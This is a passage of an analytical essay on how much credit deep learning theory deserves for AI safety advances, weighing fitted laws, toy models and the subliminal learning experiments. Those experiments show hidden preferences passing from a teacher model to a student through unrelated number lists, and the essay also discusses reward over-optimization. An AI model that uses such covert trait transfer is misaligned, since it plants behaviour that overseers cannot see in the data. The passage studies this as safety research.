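| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
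| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Only the two same-model rows meet the theorem's assumption. Models that begin pretraining with the same weights but read the text in a different order have different weights by the time fine-tuning starts. The gains are largest where the theorem applies, but they also occur elsewhere. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often took so much training that the student became worse at predicting text in general.

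Part of the signal in Pythia is simply how often the teacher uses each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only these frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling numbers across replies, which also preserves their overall frequencies, sharply reduced transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. How much of the transfer comes from frequencies therefore seems to depend on the model.

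Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They took uniformly random numbers and estimated how far a training step on each one would push a model toward naming a chosen animal. By leaving selected numbers out of the loss, they changed the model's stated favorite animal. Their estimate is the same kind of first-order calculation as in the theorem, used here to choose training data. The most effective numbers varied even between models that differed only in random seed and data order, and Long and Paulo say they are unsure why the method works.

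A related effect, phantom transfer, passes preferences between model families through ordinary written answers. It seems less mysterious than subliminal learning because, according to Feng and colleagues, later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which people and language models could often identify.

Students can acquire more than preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random network and then wrote lists of words. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student trained only on the words the teacher had chosen explained none of it.

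### Advice on model-generated data

The follow-up papers contain advice for developers but don't record any company changing how it trains models. In the 2026 *Nature* version of their paper, Cloud and colleagues recommended that safety evaluations check the origins of a model and its training data as well as the model's behavior. They also suggested monitoring a model's internal mechanisms, according to Nature Asia. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* offers one way to do this, by identifying an acquired trait from the student's LoRA correction without access to the training data.

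Feng and colleagues advise anyone auditing synthetic data to consider how developers will use it, since the training setup can determine whether the same lists have almost no effect or a strong one. Their results also cast doubt on keeping the student close to its original weights as a remedy. With 10,000 lists, students with high-rank corrections barely acquired the preference, but they acquired it strongly when training penalized the size of the correction. A 2025 method called liminal training, which keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training, suppressed transfer in small language models. When Kitkana and Arora tried the method in the digit classifier, it lowered accuracy only from 55% to 49%.

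A simpler precaution is to use a teacher with a different base model, which greatly weakens transfer through numbers. It may not help developers who train students on a teacher's full next-token probabilities. When Tang and colleagues trained students this way on text the students had written, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the teacher with a different base model passed on more of the preference than a teacher with the student's own base model.

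## Which results count as theory, and what safety credit follows

Developers could have acted on the warning about subliminal learning without the theorem or the digit classifier, because the experiments on language models were convincing on their own. Anyone who credits theory with that warning has to say which part of the work was theory and what it contributed, and the same problem comes up in most of the other cases. Few people deny that a relevant theorem is theory, so the dispute is mainly about fitted laws and toy models.

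### Laws that came before their explanations

Kepler published his law relating the length of a planet's year to its distance from the sun in 1619, and Newton derived it from gravity in 1687. Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, dates from 1662, but physicists didn't widely accept the explanation in terms of moving molecules until the nineteenth century. Simon and colleagues cite such precedents to argue that theorists can also work "top-down", starting from a measured regularity and looking for its cause. If astronomers were right to value Kepler's law before Newton explained it, theorists seem right to value scaling laws now.

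Another law from astronomy shows the risk. In the eighteenth century, Titius and Bode noticed that the planets beyond Mercury lie at distances of about 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^k from the sun, where k is a whole number and the earth's distance is 1. The formula also held for two bodies discovered later. Uranus, found in 1781, is at 19.2, where the formula gives 19.6, and the asteroid Ceres, found in 1801, is at 2.77, where it gives 2.8. But the formula failed for Neptune, found in 1846, which is at 30.1 instead of the predicted 38.8.

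An astronomer in 1845 who knew only how well Kepler's law and Bode's law fitted the known planets had little reason to expect that Kepler's would hold for Neptune and Bode's would not. Someone who knew Newton's derivation did have a reason, because Kepler's law follows from gravity for a planet at any distance, while nothing about gravity requires planets to be at the distances Bode's law gives. The derivation also gives the size of the error in Kepler's law, which ignores the planet's own mass. For Jupiter, the error in the length of the year is about one part in 2,000.

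People can also misread a fitted relation. In the early twentieth century, Hertzsprung and Russell plotted the brightness of stars against their temperature and found that most stars lay along one band. In the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan notes that a naive reader might have concluded that stars move along this band as they age. Eddington's work in the 1920s suggested instead that the stars along it differ in mass. Similarly, part of what looked like an effect of scale in Kaplan and colleagues' results came from how they counted parameters.

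Derivations can fail too. Chan mentions Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the sun was roughly 20 million years old when evidence from biology pointed to hundreds of millions of years or more. Kelvin's physics was sound, but he didn't know about the sun's main source of energy. The advantage of a derivation is that its assumptions are explicit, so other people can test them. Because the usual argument for muP has explicit assumptions about updates, Kosson and colleagues were able to show that it breaks down after the early part of training.

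Philosophers call formulas like Boyle's law "phenomenological laws." In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright argued that such laws are often true of the things they describe, while the fundamental laws that explain them are strictly true only of idealized models. If she is right, a more accurate law can explain less. For example, when Barkeshli and colleagues replaced the formula for a language model's loss with a small neural network, the network predicted the loss better but explained less. An engineer choosing a model size within the measured range doesn't need the explanation. But safety researchers mostly worry about models that are larger than any yet measured or trained differently, and they need some reason to expect the pattern to hold for those models.

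### When a toy model explains something

The argument for toy models also comes from physics. Simon and colleagues compare solvable networks to the hydrogen atom, which has a single electron, and to the Ising model, which reduces a magnet to a grid of arrows that point up or down and interact only with their neighbors. Physicists learned a great deal about ordinary matter from both.

A skeptic can answer that we can't learn whether a toy model resembles anything else by studying the toy model alone. Studying hydrogen helps physicists understand iron because quantum mechanics governs both, and they could not have learned that from hydrogen alone.

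Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, base their account on this difference. They call a toy model embedded if it is a model of a well-confirmed general theory, and autonomous if it is not. One of their embedded examples is a model of a solar system with only one planet. Newton's laws, which the model is based on, also let an astronomer work out how much the omitted planets matter. The Ising model is also embedded.

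Reutlinger and colleagues' standard example of an autonomous toy model is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of racial segregation. Agents of two colors start at random places on a grid, and an agent moves if fewer than about 30% of its neighbors share its color. Within a few rounds the grid is segregated, although no agent's rule requires a segregated neighborhood. The model ignores income and education, and it is autonomous because no confirmed theory connects its rules to a real city such as Chicago. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that embedded toy models, which do rest on a confirmed theory, can show how something actually happens if certain conditions hold, whereas some autonomous ones show only how it could happen.

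Toy networks are hard to place in this scheme. They seem embedded because gradient descent trains both them and commercial models, but nobody can yet use the equations of gradient descent to calculate how real text would change the polygons in the toy model of superposition. Because we can't estimate the effect of what the toy model leaves out, it is closer to Schelling's grid than to the one-planet solar system.

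Knowing how something could happen is still valuable for safety, because a warning often requires no more than that. The digit classifier shows that a student can acquire a skill from outputs that seem unrelated to it, and this is true even if language models behave differently. Tools require more, because someone who audits a model with a sparse autoencoder needs to know how that model actually represents its features.

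Batterman and Rice (2014) propose another test in *Minimal Model Explanations*. They argue that a very simple model explains a real system through an account of why a whole class of systems behaves alike on a large scale, making the details on which they differ irrelevant, rather than by sharing features with it. Physicists have such an account for the Ising model. They use renormalization, averaging out the finest details first and then moving to coarser and coarser descriptions. Near the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, most of the details don't affect its large-scale behavior. Fluids near a similar critical point follow the same laws, so physicists put magnets and fluids in the same universality class. Rice's rule in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* is that scientists may use an idealized model to explain a real system if both belong to the same universality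 class.

In *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, Lange objects that the account doesn't explain why the simple model explains the real system and not the other way around. He also thinks the account may reduce to the view it was meant to replace, on which a model explains by sharing the relevant features of its target. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) defends a version of that older view and argues that renormalization can't do what Batterman and Rice claim, at least not by itself.

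For deep learning, the two views call for different experiments. Researchers interested in common features look for the toy's mechanism inside a large model, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did when they found number helices in GPT-J. Testing for universality means changing the details of the toy and checking what stays the same. The polygons do badly on this test because a different loss can produce one large block of overlapping features instead. So does the trigonometric "Clock" algorithm for modular addition, because a small change to the network produces the "Pizza" algorithm. McCracken and colleagues' more abstract description covers both algorithms, so there is more reason to expect it to apply elsewhere.

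Greenspan and colleagues, who hope to apply renormalization to networks, recommend a check of this kind. It tests whether a description stays nearly the same or changes radically when the data, initialization or architecture changes slightly. They acknowledge that there is no fundamental reason for networks to fall into universality classes. For now, researchers can use the universality test to discard parts of a toy model, but not to show that the remaining parts hold in a language model.

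Some uses of toy models don't require the model to resemble a real system. *Talk about toy models* argues that toy models can serve important purposes without representing anything, and gives the example of the Kac ring, a very simple model from statistical mechanics. Interpretability researchers use toy networks in a similar way when they test an autoencoder on data whose true features they chose themselves. An autoencoder that fails this test is unlikely to be reliable on a language model, where nobody can check the features it finds against the true ones.

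### Chan and Vaintrob on unfinished physics

Chan's most detailed statement of what he wants from a theory came in an exchange with Dmitry Vaintrob, a co-author of Greenspan's who works at Principles of Intelligence. Vaintrob asked Chan to imagine that people with the physics known before the Second World War feared that the sun would destroy the earth. They would have had rough heuristics (such as treating a star as an ideal radiator), unexplained lines in the spectra of light, an almost exact solution for hydrogen, a few useful limits, and crude instruments. None of these explained the sun, but physicists improved and combined them until they had a theory that did.

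Vaintrob thinks that sparse autoencoders, infinite-size limits and toy problems like modular addition are pieces of this kind. He argues that until researchers have enough of these pieces, any theory will explain only a tiny fraction of what people observe, so the field isn't necessarily on the wrong track just because no current tool explains a language model. He also thinks Chan was wrong to give a single verdict on theory that covers very different kinds of work.

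Chan replied that physicists of the time knew far more about the sun than this suggests. By the mid-1930s, they knew that it was mostly hydrogen and helium, and they had a good idea of where its energy came from, because four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than the helium nucleus they can form. They had statistical relations between the mass, brightness and temperature of stars, and they knew roughly how slowly stars change. They also knew about white dwarfs and had proposed neutron stars. In Chan's view, scaling laws are the counterpart to the statistical relations in deep learning theory in 2026, and the infinite-size limits are perhaps rudimentary counterparts to white dwarfs and neutron stars. Chan sees almost no counterpart to the knowledge of the sun's composition or energy source, which for deep learning would be an account of how gradient descent produces capable systems. Vaintrob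 accepted the corrections and called his history a cartoon.

Chan said that people should invest much more in theory. But he wanted any approach that aims to explain large parts of deep learning to offer a clear new insight, comparable to relativity or quantum mechanics, that sets it apart from learning theory before 2019. Without one, he would be skeptical of the approach until it produced interesting empirical results. He thought that singular learning theory had such insights, for example that older theorists had failed to account for degenerate solutions. Vaintrob answered that these ideas are older and mostly have nothing to do with singularities. He instead offered an insight from mean-field theory, which is that the neural tangent kernel describes small departures from a trivial solution, while mean-field theorists have found nontrivial starting solutions that behave better. He added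 that in unpublished work, so far only for Bayesian learners, this explains how a network can learn, from a manageable number of examples, any mechanism that fits in a small circuit.

Chan thinks learning mechanics does badly by these criteria. *Quick Paper Review* accuses the field of retrodiction, and Chan added in the exchange with Vaintrob that it had "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting". Unlike the more ambitious kinds of interpretability, learning mechanics is not meant to reveal which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a network.

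The complaint about retrodiction is weaker than it sounds. Newton's derivation of Kepler's law was also a retrodiction, and it was impressive because the same theory went on to predict new things. Learning mechanics has one clear success of that kind, muP. Simon and colleagues also list new optimizers and a method that uses the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's outputs to its training data. So even the lazy limit, which Chan considers a poor description of real networks, has had some practical use.

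The charge of lowered ambition matters more for safety than for science. A modest theory can still be good science, but Simon and colleagues deliberately leave a model's goals and personality, which safety researchers most want to understand, to a higher level of study that they compare to psychology. A complete learning mechanics might therefore be a great scientific achievement and still contribute to safety only indirectly, for instance by showing interpretability researchers which of their assumptions hold.

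Vaintrob's analogy describes a young science that succeeded, but a field whose pieces never fit together would look much the same at this stage. Chan's list of what physicists knew at a given date is a better test of progress. Still, his two criteria don't pick out work that has helped safety. By his own account, singular learning theory has new insights and muP has empirical results, but neither has led to a safety advance yet. Sparse autoencoders have led to one, and he credits them to toy models, which he leaves out of deep learning theory.

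### The cases under each standard

The table shows how a supporter of each standard could judge the cases, and it splits proved bounds into two rows. "Partly" means that only part of the result qualifies, or that the result qualifies only in an idealized setting.

| Case | Proof | Physics-style | Fitted-law | Toy-network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization bounds for language models | Yes | No, too loose to predict the real gap | No | No |
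| Randomized smoothing | Yes | No | No | No |
| muP | Yes, at infinite width | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Singular learning theory | Yes, for Bayesian learners | Partly | No | Partly |
| Scaling laws for loss | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Reward over-optimization | Partly, the rise only | Partly | Yes | No |
| Superposition | Partly | Yes, in small networks | No | Yes |
| Modular addition | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
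| Subliminal learning | Yes, for one small step | Partly | No | Partly |

Some of these entries are debatable. One could count muP as a fitted law because engineers can find the rule by experiment and it holds at new widths, or exclude it because theorists derived it. The number of standards a result satisfies is a poor guide to its value for safety. muP satisfies the most and has no known safety use, whereas people can use randomized smoothing, which satisfies only one, to certify a classifier.

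If only theorems count as theory, theory gets credit for that certificate, which covers small changes to an image's pixels. It also gets a small share of the credit for the warning about subliminal learning, because the theorem makes it unlikely that the effect is limited to one company's models. Theory has no comparable guarantee for language models, which most safety researchers now study.

Under the physics-style standard alone, theory gets credit for almost no safety advances. The best result that meets this standard is muP. The formulas that predict when a toy network switches from one arrangement of features to another also meet it, but training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require them.

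Under the fitted-law standard, theory could be credited with the forecast that larger models would keep improving, and partly with the idea of regulating models by the computation used to train them. It could also be credited with the curve for reward over-optimization, though researchers have used the experiment more than the curve.

Deep learning theory has its strongest claim to safety advances if results on toy networks count as theory. Theory then deserves part of the credit for the sparse autoencoders that Anthropic and OpenAI have used to investigate misbehaving models. The work on modular addition also suggests a way to detect new capabilities during training, but it has not yet produced a working method.

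### Three grounds for credit

These claims differ in kind. Researchers may have derived a safety tool from the work, used it to explain an existing tool, or taken a warning from it.

Randomized smoothing is the clearest example of a derived tool, because its certificate is the theorem applied to one image. Sparse autoencoders are only partly derived from theory. Researchers designed and tested them in part on toy models of superposition, but Yun and colleagues had applied dictionary learning to a transformer a year before the toy network appeared. To that extent, the toy network explained why an existing method should work.

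An explanation deserves safety credit if it changes how people use the method it explains. Developers were using KL penalties with reward models long before Kwa and colleagues proved that such a penalty can fail when extreme errors in the reward model are common. Developers can act on that result by measuring how often a reward model makes very large errors. A proof that the penalty works in cases where everyone already knew it worked would have been good mathematics, but it would not have helped safety.

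A warning can rest on fairly weak evidence, since a plausible danger may justify precautions, but a reassurance should require stronger evidence. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, an essay that recommends studying the general regularities of neural networks, offers a possible reassurance for those who fear an abrupt jump in ability. If networks learn the most useful skills first, as one explanation of scaling laws assumes, a small set of skills that suddenly made a model much more capable should appear early in training, not late. But the essay describes such findings as plausible hypotheses, and a developer who relaxed because of one would be taking a serious risk.

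It also matters whether an advance would have happened without the particular people involved, or without that kind of work. Only its dependence on the kind of work helps decide between the four standards.

Finding the exact radius for randomized smoothing required a proof, but it probably didn't require the particular researchers who found it. Others had already proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees, so somebody else would probably have found the radius before long. Whoever did would still have had to prove a theorem, because a certificate without a proof is only a guess.

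Toy models were less essential to sparse autoencoders, since Yun and colleagues had managed without one. Greenspan and colleagues say that researchers adopted sparse autoencoders within a year of the toy-model paper. That speed could mean that the toy network accelerated the work, or that the field was about to build them anyway. Without the toy network, sparse autoencoders would probably have arrived later and with less investment.

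The forecast from scaling laws would also have come anyway. Simon and colleagues cite a 2017 study of such laws by Hestness and colleagues, three years before Kaplan's, and anyone could have seen that GPT-3 was better than its predecessors. The curves made the forecast earlier and more precise, which took many careful measurements but no derivation.

The test for reward over-optimization, which takes few resources to run, and the warning about subliminal learning each required an experiment but no formula. The advice to stop rewarding guesses on benchmarks follows from the scoring rule alone.

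The question hardly arises for muP in connection with safety, though engineers could have fitted a similar rule. The generalization bounds, singular learning theory and the work on modular addition have not yet produced a safety advance that could have come some other way.

If "theory" means more than careful measurement, only the robustness certificate, of all these advances, clearly required the kind of work that its standard calls theory. The others can still matter, because a warning that arrives two years early can be very valuable, and so can a tool that attracts funding sooner.

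### Who gains from each definition

The advances themselves stay the same when the definition changes. What changes is which field gets the credit:

| Advance | If only theorems count as theory | If all four standards count |
|---|---|---|
| Certified image classifiers | Theory | Theory |
| Sparse autoencoders in model investigations | Interpretability | Theory, in part |
| Early forecasts of larger models' progress | Experiment | Theory |
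| A cheap test for reward over-optimization | Experiment | Theory, through the fitted curve |
| The warning about subliminal learning | Experiment | Mostly experiment |

Theory's credit grows from one advance to a share in nearly all of them, but both columns contain five advances. All of the added credit comes from interpretability or experiment, and reassigning it makes no model safer.

Each definition also suits somebody's argument. Simon and colleagues want to recruit people to learning mechanics, and counting scaling laws and solvable toy networks as part of it strengthens their case. Greenspan and colleagues use the history of autoencoders to support their plan to build a toy model of renormalization and then a general tool. Chan can compare theory unfavorably with toy models only because he assigns the toy models to interpretability, his own field. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning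 Theory'* concentrates on classical learning theory, criticizes its assumptions, limits, metrics and aims, and recommends building on singular learning theory instead.

None of this shows bad faith. Chan has praised theorists when he thought they deserved it, and in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* he reversed part of his verdict after reading more. A broad definition can also be useful because it encourages people who prove theorems to talk to people who run experiments.

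Problems arise when someone uses a broad definition of theory to describe past successes and a narrow one to choose what to support next. Suppose a foundation learns that theory gave safety researchers sparse autoencoders, and so decides to fund theorems about infinitely wide networks. Those theorems may be worth funding, but the success of sparse autoencoders is little evidence that they are, because researchers developed sparse autoencoders by testing a hypothesis on a toy network and scaling up an old method from applied mathematics. A foundation that wants more results of that kind should look for researchers who work that way, whether or not they call themselves theorists.
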